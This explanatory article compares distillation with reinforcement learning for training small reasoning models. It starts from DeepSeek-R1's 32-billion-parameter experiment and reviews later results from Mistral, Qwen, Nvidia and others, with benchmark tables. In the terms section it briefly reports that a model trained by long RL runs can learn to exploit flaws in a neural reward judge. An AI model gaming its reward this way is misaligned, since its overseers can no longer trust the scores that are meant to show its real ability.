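# DeepSeek-R1's finding that distillation beats reinforcement learning for small reasoning models

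## What did DeepSeek compare, and what did it find?

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long passage of working before it gives an answer. Most of the accompanying paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), covers how R1 was trained, but a short discussion near the end compares two ways to give a much smaller model the same kind of ability. DeepSeek trained two copies of the same open model, which has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One copy learned to imitate text from R1 (distillation), and the other learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The distilled model scored higher on every test. On a school mathematics competition, it solved about 22 of 30 problems, while the other model solved about 14.

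### Terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been further trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

Supervised fine-tuning is one way to train a language model further. Developers supply example texts and adjust the model's parameters to make each token in them more probable given the tokens before it. Here, the examples are reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer, often with the false starts left in.

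In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates its own solutions to a question instead of copying examples, and receives a reward when an automatic check finds the answer correct. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with a reference answer; for a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek used fixed rules like these when it trained for reasoning from scratch, because in long RL runs a model can learn to exploit the flaws of a neural network that judges its answers. Below, "direct RL" means RL on a small model that has not first learned from a stronger model's traces.

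Distillation means training a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. The practice predates reasoning models. Google introduced the language model BERT in 2018, and other developers distilled it into a smaller version, DistilBERT, the next year, according to Quanta Magazine. In classic distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. DeepSeek used a simpler method, training its students only on the teacher's finished text through supervised fine-tuning. The newsletter TheSequence (2026) describes this method as "just next-token prediction on the teacher's transcripts" and ranks the distillation of reasoning models among the most common techniques in frontier AI since R1.

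### The teacher

DeepSeek made two large reasoning models from one base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. It trained R1-Zero with RL alone. During training, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition with 30 problems across two papers, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later revised the final figure to 77.9%. However, R1-Zero's written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

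DeepSeek built R1 to fix this. The company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable traces, ran RL on it, and used the resulting checkpoint to generate a large set of new examples. It then fine-tuned the original base model on that set and finished with another round of RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, about level with the 79.2% of OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the time.

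### The distillation arm

DeepSeek also trained the small models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had collected midway through R1's training. About 600,000 were reasoning samples. For each question, DeepSeek drew several solutions from the partly trained R1, kept only the correct ones, and discarded those that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. About half of all the samples are mathematics and about a quarter are code. The samples average 5,355 tokens each, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion.

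DeepSeek used six open models as students, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained each on the set two or three times in batches of 64 examples, without RL. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics, and the larger Llama student from a version that already followed instructions. The other three were plain base models.

The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*. Every column except the last shows pass@1, the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, which DeepSeek estimated by averaging over many samples per question. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond contains doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains recent programming-contest problems. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates competitors using a system similar to the one used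 in chess.

| Student's starting model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
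| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |

In the January 2025 results, the 32-billion-parameter student beat OpenAI's o1-mini on AIME, 72.6% to 63.6%, and on every other test in the table except Codeforces. The checkpoint that wrote the reasoning traces it trained on scored only slightly higher on AIME, at 74.0% by DeepSeek's own count. The transfer could be uneven, however. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, outscored GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model, on AIME (28.9% to 9.3%), but trailed it by 16 points on both the science questions and LiveCodeBench.

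### The reinforcement learning arm

The small models that did well after distillation might have done just as well under the RL that produced R1-Zero. DeepSeek tested this at one size. It took the base version of Qwen2.5-32B, which was also the starting point for its 32-billion-parameter distilled model, and trained it by RL on math, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model is named DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B in the first version of the paper and Qwen2.5-32B-Zero in later ones.

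Each step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 solutions to each, with a ceiling of 32,768 tokens per solution. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then graded every solution against the other 15 in its group. With a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the grade, or advantage, is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

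Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct solutions more probable and the wrong ones less so. To prevent sudden large changes in the model, the training objective limits how much a single update can gain by shifting a solution's probability. It also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. If all 16 solutions are wrong, or all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

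With 32 questions per step and 16 solutions per question, the RL run produced more than 5 million solutions over 10,000 steps. The distilled model trained on 800,000 ready-made examples two or three times each, for a total of 1.6 to 2.4 million passes. The gap in computation is probably wider than these counts suggest, because under RL the model has to write every solution, token by token, before it can learn from it. DeepSeek did not publish the computing time for either 32-billion-parameter run, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exact ratio.

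### The head-to-head result

| Test (pass@1, %) | Distilled from R1 | Direct RL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.6 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| MATH-500 | 94.3 | 91.6 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 | 7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 | 17.0 |

The AIME scores correspond to 21.8 of 30 problems for the distilled model and 14.1 for the RL model. AIME is a small test, with each problem worth 3.3 points, but a gap of nearly eight problems is hard to attribute to luck, and the distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench. The gap remained when DeepSeek had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times and took the most common answer, with the distilled model getting 25 problems right and the RL model 18. Both models scored above 90% on MATH-500, which left little room for a difference.

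RL brought the model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from the Qwen team, which scored 50.0% on AIME and 41.9% on LiveCodeBench. That was a respectable result by the standards of open models in early 2025, but it fell well short of what the same base model reached through distillation from R1.

One of DeepSeek's two conclusions was that distilling a stronger model into a smaller one works very well, while a small model that relies on large-scale RL needs enormous computing power and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". Many retellings state this more strongly than the paper does, and the conclusion applies only to the kind of RL that the paper describes.

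The other conclusion in *DeepSeek-R1* is often omitted. DeepSeek wrote that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the present "boundaries of intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. On this reading, RL on a large model produces an ability, and distillation transfers it to another model with less compute. The experiment is consistent with that view but does not test it, because although no student in the table outscored R1 on any of the tests, DeepSeek did not try to train one to surpass its teacher.

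DeepSeek compared distillation alone with RL alone. It also reported that applying RL to the distilled models "yields significant further gains", but it published no scores for this combination and left it for other researchers to explore.

### Reinforcement learning on smaller models

In September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the work, the DeepSeek-AI Team's *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The team had added technical detail in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplement contains two findings about RL on models with fewer than 32 billion parameters that seem at first to contradict each other.

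Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RL on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and didn't become more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. It advised other researchers to use large models when testing whether RL from scratch works.

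In the same document, DeepSeek reports that RL did work on a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek chose this model because it was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1. Web text from after o1's launch may contain reasoning traces, and a base model pretrained on such text could draw on those traces during RL instead of discovering how to reason by itself. Qwen2-Math-7B was released too early to have been trained on that text. After about 10,000 RL updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct, the version Qwen trained to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%.

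DeepSeek did not reconcile the two findings, but the most likely explanation is that the starting models differed. GRPO learns from a question only if the model solves it in some but not all of its attempts. In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with about 81% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. Qwen2-Math-7B specializes in mathematics, so it presumably started closer to the 10% case. DeepSeek did not name the 7-billion-parameter model that failed. It did say that pretraining on plenty of mathematics and code enables its own large base model to "generate plausible solution candidates" for RL to pick from. If this explanation is right, parameter count is partly a proxy for how often the model already succeeds. DeepSeek may also have improved the recipe between the runs, but it gave no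 dates that would settle this.

The standards of comparison also differ. Going from 7.9% to 22.3% nearly triples the score, but 22.3% is still fewer than seven problems out of 30. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on R1's traces solved almost 17. That student started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a newer model, so the comparison isn't fair, and the base model may account for some of the ten-problem difference. Even so, RL can improve a well-prepared small model considerably and still leave it far behind a distilled one.

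### Limits of the design

DeepSeek compared distillation and RL from the same starting model only at 32 billion parameters. The other five distilled models have no matching RL-trained version, so the general claim that distillation works better than RL for small models rests on one size and one base model, plus indirect evidence from the 7- and 16-billion-parameter runs.

DeepSeek also reported only one run of one RL recipe. A poor choice of learning rate, question set or stopping point would lower the RL score without affecting the distilled score, and readers could not detect this from the published table. Other groups have since tried different recipes. The two models also trained on different material. The distilled model's data included 200,000 general samples and some logic puzzles, while the RL model trained on mathematics, code and science. The table has no row for Qwen2.5-32B before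 either kind of training, so it shows the gap between the two finished models but not how much either improved.

The comparison's largest omission is the computing used to train the teacher. When DeepSeek called distillation economical, it counted only the computing done after the 800,000 examples existed. DeepSeek could produce those examples only because it had first run large-scale RL on a model with 671 billion parameters. Leaving out that computing is reasonable for a developer who can download R1 or its output, but a developer with no teacher to copy would have to train one first.

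## Has the result held up in later tests?

Later tests have confirmed only part of DeepSeek's result. They show that distillation is an effective way to make a small reasoning model and takes little compute, but their results differ on whether direct RL on a small model has to perform much worse. In June 2025 the French company Mistral ran its own version of the experiment on a 24-billion-parameter model, and the two methods scored almost the same on AIME 2024.

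Much of the other evidence cited for or against DeepSeek's finding comes from experiments with a different design. Some researchers start from a model already trained on a teacher's traces, then test whether RL or more distillation improves it further. Others run RL after distillation and measure how much it adds. DeepSeek tested how well a small model does with RL alone, which neither design measures.

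### Distillation against direct RL

Mistral described its experiment in *Magistral* (2025). It first trained a teacher, Magistral Medium, by running RL on its existing Mistral Medium 3 model without traces from any other reasoning model. It then trained a smaller model, Mistral Small 3, in three ways:

- For the distilled version, Mistral gathered correct solutions from the teacher's RL run, added the teacher's responses to a large set of public prompts, and mixed in 10% general instruction data. It trained for four passes and kept the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score.
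- For the RL-only version, it used no teacher traces.
- For the combined version, it ran RL on the distilled model. Mistral released this one as Magistral Small.

In the scores below, "majority of 64" is the score for the most common of 64 answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from dozens of subjects.

| Test (%) | RL only | Distilled | Distilled, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
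| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2025, majority of 64 | 66.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 42.4 | 44.6 | 47.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6.1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Mistral wrote that its "findings contradict" DeepSeek's observation about small models. The RL-only model led the distilled model by 0.4 points on AIME 2024, or about an eighth of one problem, and also led on MATH-500, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The distilled model led on AIME 2025 and on code.

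DeepSeek's distilled model beat its RL-only model by nearly 26 points on AIME 2024. Mistral found almost no gap, mostly because its RL-only model scored 19 points higher than DeepSeek's, despite having fewer parameters. Its distilled model also scored 7 points lower than DeepSeek's.

A better RL recipe may explain some of this. Mistral used DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, but removed the penalty for drifting from a reference model and gave unlikely tokens more room to become likely. It also dropped questions whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong. Before training, it cut its set of mathematics problems from 699,000 to 38,000, using a 24-billion-parameter model already trained with RL to make the final selection of hard but solvable problems. DeepSeek reported a single RL run, and Mistral's result suggests that RL can do more for a model of this size than that run showed. But Mistral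 did not try DeepSeek's recipe on its own model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the change in recipe.

The RL-only model may also have had a head start. Mistral distilled into the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Small 3, but described the RL-only run simply as "on top of Mistral Small 3". In a separate RL experiment on a 24-billion-parameter model, the starting checkpoint already scored 32.2% on AIME 2024, higher than the 26.8% of the larger Mistral Medium 3. If the RL-only run began from the same checkpoint, it started far ahead of DeepSeek's run, which used a plain base model. Even the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek's starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored only 18.8% in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). A model that already solves about a third of the problems gets useful feedback from RL right away. Mistral's experiment is therefore good evidence that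 RL can work well on a small model, but weaker evidence about RL from a plain base model.

The teachers also differed in strength. Magistral Medium scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, while R1 scored 79.8%. In both experiments the distilled student finished seven or eight points below its teacher, so Mistral's student might have beaten the RL-only model if it had learned from R1. In September 2026, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues reported in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that RL beat distillation in almost every pair when the teacher was modest and both methods used the same questions. The most likely interpretation is that distillation wins by a wide margin only when the teacher is much stronger than the student could become through RL alone.

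### Two readings of Mistral's table

Mistral published its table as evidence against DeepSeek's finding, but three months later Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) cited it in support. Their paper, *Scale or Reason?*, studied when small models benefit from distilled reasoning traces. To justify leaving RL out of their experiments, they averaged the table's nine rows and got 60.71 for the distilled model and 58.91 for the RL-only model.

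The arithmetic is correct, but two majority-vote rows account for 13.3 of the distilled model's 16.2-point lead in total score across all nine rows. Those two rows use the same AIME problems as the pass@1 rows, so the average counts those problems twice. Without them, the distilled model averages about 54.2 and the RL-only model about 53.8. LiveCodeBench also appears twice, with the distilled model ahead both times. Also merging those two rows into one puts the RL-only model ahead, 55.4 to 55.2. Since the order depends on choices like these, the result is most fairly described as a tie.

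Boizard and colleagues also wrote that the reports from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral all show small models doing worse with RL alone. But Mistral had concluded the opposite, and Qwen's published comparison started from a distilled model. The claim has since become a standard lesson. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in summarizing what the field has learned, describes distilled small models as "often outperforming direct RL training of small models". "Often" is defensible for models distilled from a strong teacher, but the general claim about small models still rests heavily on DeepSeek's one comparison.

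### QwQ-32B, a possible counterexample

In 2025, Qwen released QwQ-32B, the finished version of QwQ-32B-Preview, which DeepSeek's RL run had roughly matched. The finished version did much better. It has the same number of parameters as the largest Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and it beat that model on every mathematics, science and code test in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. QwQ-32B scored 79.5% to the distilled model's 72.6% on AIME 2024, 69.5% to 49.6% on AIME 2025, and 62.7% to 54.5% on LiveCodeBench. The AIME 2025 lead is less certain, because *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), by Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia, lists a gap about half as large, 65.8% to 54.9%.

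QwQ-32B would be a strong counterexample to DeepSeek's conclusion if Qwen trained it by RL alone. But Qwen has not disclosed the model's training data, and it may have first fine-tuned the model on traces from a stronger system. In that case, QwQ-32B would be an example of distillation followed by RL.

MiMo-7B-RL, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, scored 68.2% on AIME 2024, almost 13 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. However, as Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Xiaomi had pretrained the base model on a large amount of synthetic reasoning data from an advanced reasoning model. Some of the apparent benefit of RL may therefore have come from this earlier training on another model's output.

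Qwen's later models also weaken the case against distillation based on QwQ-32B. Qwen3-14B, which Qwen trained by distillation from larger Qwen3 models, has fewer than half as many parameters as QwQ-32B and scored about the same, with 79.3% on AIME 2024 and 70.4% on AIME 2025. But it had the advantage of a newer base model, which Qwen rates as comparable to the old 32-billion-parameter one.

### RL against more distillation

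The clearest evidence for distillation after DeepSeek's paper came from Qwen in May 2025. The team started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on answers written by larger models. They trained one copy further with RL and another with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and the teacher scores each token. Both used only mathematics and code questions. The table gives the results from the *Qwen3 Technical Report*; pass@64 is the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

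| Test (%) | Distilled starting point | After RL | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, pass@64 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| AIME 2025, pass@64 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours for this step | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

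On-policy distillation gave higher scores on every test for a tenth of the computing time. This comparison is better controlled than DeepSeek's in two respects, since both copies started from the same published scores and Qwen reported the GPU hours for each run, though those hours do not include training the teacher. Although Qwen called its RL run "direct", the model had already been through distillation. RL also produced a substantial gain of 12.6 points on AIME 2024. Qwen showed that, once a small model can reason, a strong teacher can improve it faster than RL can.

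Most of Qwen's tenfold saving probably came from needing fewer updates or shorter solutions, if its runs were similar to those analyzed in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026). That paper finds that a single update takes about the same computation in RL and on-policy distillation. Each method needs one pass through the student, one through a second model (a reference copy for RL, the teacher for distillation), and one backward pass to adjust the parameters. On-policy distillation needs slightly more computation per update if the teacher is larger.

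Qwen also stressed that RL did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts (pass@64), though it made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. The evidence is thin, because even on-policy distillation increased that number by only one problem in each year's AIME, and the starting model already solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, which left little room to improve.

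Chen and colleagues found the opposite pattern with a different RL recipe. They applied RL to two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled models, first on about 49,000 mathematics problems and then on 8,520 programming problems. Both models improved at pass@64 as well as pass@1. On LiveCodeBench v6, where a lucky guess is unlikely, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 10 points higher than it had before RL, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. RL can therefore extend the range of problems a small model solves, at least with this recipe.

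They mainly wanted to challenge the view, supported by both DeepSeek and an earlier Nvidia project, Llama-Nemotron, that RL is worthwhile only for the largest models. The pass@1 scores below compare their models with OpenMath-Nemotron, a family of similarly sized math models trained only by distillation.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
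| The same model after RL | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 74.8 | 61.2 | not listed |
| R1-distilled 14B | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| The same model after RL | 78.6 | 67.4 | 61.1 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 76.3 | 63.0 | 19.3 |

At 14 billion parameters, the model trained with RL scored higher on both years of AIME, and it even beat the 32-billion-parameter version of OpenMath-Nemotron. At 7 billion, the specialized distilled model scored 6 to 8 points higher. That fits DeepSeek's claim that RL works less well on smaller models, although two sizes are not enough to establish a trend.

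RL has a clearer advantage on code. OpenMath-Nemotron-14B, distilled using only mathematics traces, scored 19.3% on LiveCodeBench. When Chen and colleagues applied RL to the R1-distilled 14B model using only mathematics problems, its LiveCodeBench score rose from 53.1% to 58.9%. The RL-trained models only slightly outscored models distilled specifically for programming, by 51.8% to 51.3% at 7 billion parameters and 61.1% to 59.4% at 14 billion.

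These comparisons are less controlled than Qwen's, because the competing distilled models were trained on different data and did not start from the R1-distilled checkpoints. The RL runs also depended on R1. Their starting models had been trained on its traces, and the researchers used R1 to filter the training problems, discarding mathematics problems that it consistently failed to solve.

### Distillation followed by RL

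DeepSeek published no scores for models trained with RL after distillation, but Mistral and Nvidia did. *Magistral* reports that adding RL to the distilled model raised its single-answer (pass@1) score by 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 7.2 points on AIME 2025. The combined model also beat the RL-only model on nearly every test; one exception was GPQA, where it scored slightly lower. However, adding RL lowered the distilled model's majority-vote score on AIME 2024 from 90.0% to 83.3%, a difference of two problems.

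Better distillation still helps when RL follows it, but the benefit shrinks. Liu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter base model that DeepSeek had used on seven sets of R1's traces, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Models trained on larger sets scored higher, and the best reached 62.0% on AIME 2024, against 55.5% for DeepSeek's distilled model. The researchers then applied the same RL recipe to distilled models of different quality. Two that began 6.6 points apart on AIME 2024 finished 1.6 points apart after the mathematics stages of RL.

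After the full training recipe, which also included programming problems, the best student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and 64.8% on AIME 2025. That was two points below OpenMath-Nemotron-7B on the 2024 test but almost four points above it on the 2025 test. The earlier 7-billion-parameter model had scored lower on both tests, so part of its deficit came from a weaker starting point rather than a limit on what RL can do at that size.

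Distillation can also improve a model after RL, even without a stronger teacher. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on a sharpened version of its own probabilities, which made its likelier answers even likelier. With GRPO followed by this distillation, the model's AIME score rose from 4.2% to 12.9%, higher than with either method alone. The scores are low partly because the experiment capped each solution at 3,500 tokens, while DeepSeek's distillation examples averaged more than 5,000. The experiment offers little guidance on what happens with a strong teacher and long traces.

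Developers have combined the methods in different ways. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen began with a small amount of fine-tuning on traces from QwQ-32B, then used RL to raise the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. It trained its smaller models by distillation instead. Nvidia used both methods for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a March 2026 model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. As Yang, Liu and colleagues describe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia first fine-tuned it on millions of examples from larger open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. It then ran a series of RL stages for different skills, such as following instructions, programming and using software tools.

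Partway through training, Nvidia added a round of on-policy distillation, using earlier checkpoints of the same model as teachers, to restore abilities that had declined during RL. On AIME 2025, a checkpoint that scored 89.9% reached 92.0% within 30 steps of this distillation, compared with 91.0% after 25 steps of GRPO. The one-point difference is about a third of a problem, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. The comparison also did not involve a stronger teacher.

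The choice of mathematics teacher is more informative, because Yang and colleagues used the checkpoint from the end of fine-tuning, before any RL. They wrote that a score of 92.0% matched this checkpoint's level, and the finished model scored 92.4%. Nearly all of the finished model's ability on this test therefore came from imitating larger models, and the later RL stages mainly improved other skills. For comparison, the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored about 50% to 55% on the same problems.

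## Why would imitating a stronger model beat trial and error?

A model that imitates a stronger one gets far more feedback from each solution than a model that learns by trial and error. The stronger model's solutions can also contain steps that the student would almost never try on its own. Researchers broadly agree about the amount of feedback but disagree about whether distillation gives a student abilities that reinforcement learning could not.

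### Feedback from each solution

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's solution minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log p(next token | question, solution so far),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote, and the sum covers every token in the solution. A token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most at the points where the teacher did something it did not expect. An average solution in DeepSeek's training set provides more than 5,000 of these corrections.

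R1's reinforcement learning assigns a single reward to each solution, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage equally to every token. If a solution fails because of one arithmetic error, training discourages the correct steps along with the error.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) shows that a question adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update when every solution in its group is wrong. If the model's success rate is s, a group of 16 contains at least one correct solution with probability 1 − (1 − s)^16, which is about 97% when s is 20%. When s is 1%, roughly 85% of groups contain no correct solution and so add nothing to that part of the update. A teacher's solution provides feedback on the same problem even if the student never solves it.

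Some forms of RL can still learn when every attempt fails. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave wrong solutions a reward of −1 and kept that penalty even when a whole group failed. This makes the model less likely to repeat those wrong answers, but it still has no correct one to learn from.

### How on-policy distillation works

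Imitation has a weakness of its own, which is that the student practices only on the teacher's text. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a position it did not see in training, and the errors can compound. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher score the student's own work. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the American AI company published in October 2025, describes four steps:

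1. Choose a teacher model that can report the probability it gives to each token of a text.
2. Have the student write solutions, and record the probability it gave each token.
3. Run the teacher once over the same solutions to get its probability for each token.
4. Give each token the advantage log p(teacher) − log p(student), and apply an ordinary RL update.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the advantage is about −2.3 and training makes the token less probable. If the teacher gave it 0.9 instead, the advantage is about +0.6 and the token becomes more probable. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is the average of log p(student) − log p(teacher) over the student's own text. This divergence is zero when the two models behave identically.

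In one example, a student model treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The tokens that began its mistaken lines of thought received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed from what came before. A single reward for the whole solution could not have shown where the error was.

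Thinking Machines Lab also ran an experiment that separates the effect of this feedback from the effect of a larger teacher. It trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, and the company estimated that it used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. The company interprets this as evidence that RL uses most of its computation to search for a strategy that works, which a student with a teacher can skip. That explains why distillation needs less computation, but it does not fully explain why DeepSeek's RL model was still far behind the distilled model after more than 10,000 steps.

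### What a student learns from 920 solutions

One possible reason is that R1's traces contain habits that RL on a small model rarely discovers. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how few traces a student needs. They had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept them all, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, the base model in DeepSeek's comparison, for five passes over the set. They compared the result with three open models that other groups had trained by RL from the same base.

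| Model | Training problems | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Average tokens per AIME 2024 solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | – | 16.8 | 8.3 | 34.9 | 1,148 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 8,000 | 27.3 | 10.2 | 48.4 | 1,182 |
| ORZ-32B | 57,000 | 41.9 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 10,174 |
| DAPO-32B | 17,000 | 50.6 | 32.9 | 48.7 | 7,916 |
| Distilled from R1 | 920 | 61.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 13,975 |

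DeepSeek's own table omits the base model's score. If this score is comparable to those in the table, DeepSeek's RL added about 30 points on AIME 2024 and its distillation added about 56.

A set of 920 solutions seems too small to teach much new mathematics, so Hu and colleagues looked for a change in how the model worked. They counted words in the models' AIME 2024 solutions. The distilled model often used words of hesitation, such as "wait" and "maybe", and words that mark a change of direction, such as "but" and "alternatively". Its word use closely resembled R1's. The RL models wrote much more like the base model, in orderly steps, and almost never used "alternatively". This fits how RL works, since it can reward a habit only if the model sometimes shows it.

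The researchers then blocked the distilled model from producing the words that most set it apart. Its AIME 2024 score fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about level with the best RL model, while its score on the easier MATH-500 fell by only two points. In one solution, the model switched to Chinese to express the same doubts and changes of plan, so the habit behind the words doesn't seem to depend on them. The size of the drop is harder to interpret, because the banned list included ordinary words such as "but" and "me", and losing those might hurt any long answer.

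Reflective words are also an unreliable measure of good reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) found that RL made models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters more accurate, even though the models used fewer reflective words and their solutions stayed about the same length.

### Does RL add new abilities?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL makes a base model's existing solutions more likely, while distillation adds new ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but their base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128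 attempts. By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored higher than its base model at every k.

A model can become more accurate with one attempt per problem but less likely to succeed when given many. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up example in which one model solves two problems 90% of the time and a third 0.3% of the time, while another solves each of the three 50% of the time. With one attempt per problem, the first model averages 60% and the second 50%. With 256 attempts, the first averages about 85%, while the second is almost certain to solve all three. RL can push a model toward the first pattern because most groups of answers sampled for the hardest problems are entirely wrong. Easier problems then determine the updates, which can make rare correct solutions to the hard ones even rarer.

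Kim and colleagues also asked why distillation widened the range of problems a model could solve. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a stronger teacher's correct solutions, but only for problems the smaller model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. They aimed to transfer the teacher's way of reasoning without adding new knowledge. Single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but the advantage disappeared when the models had many attempts at each problem. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size did solve a wider range of problems. Within 256 attempts, it solved 21 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (70.0%), compared with 17 (56.7%) for the base model.

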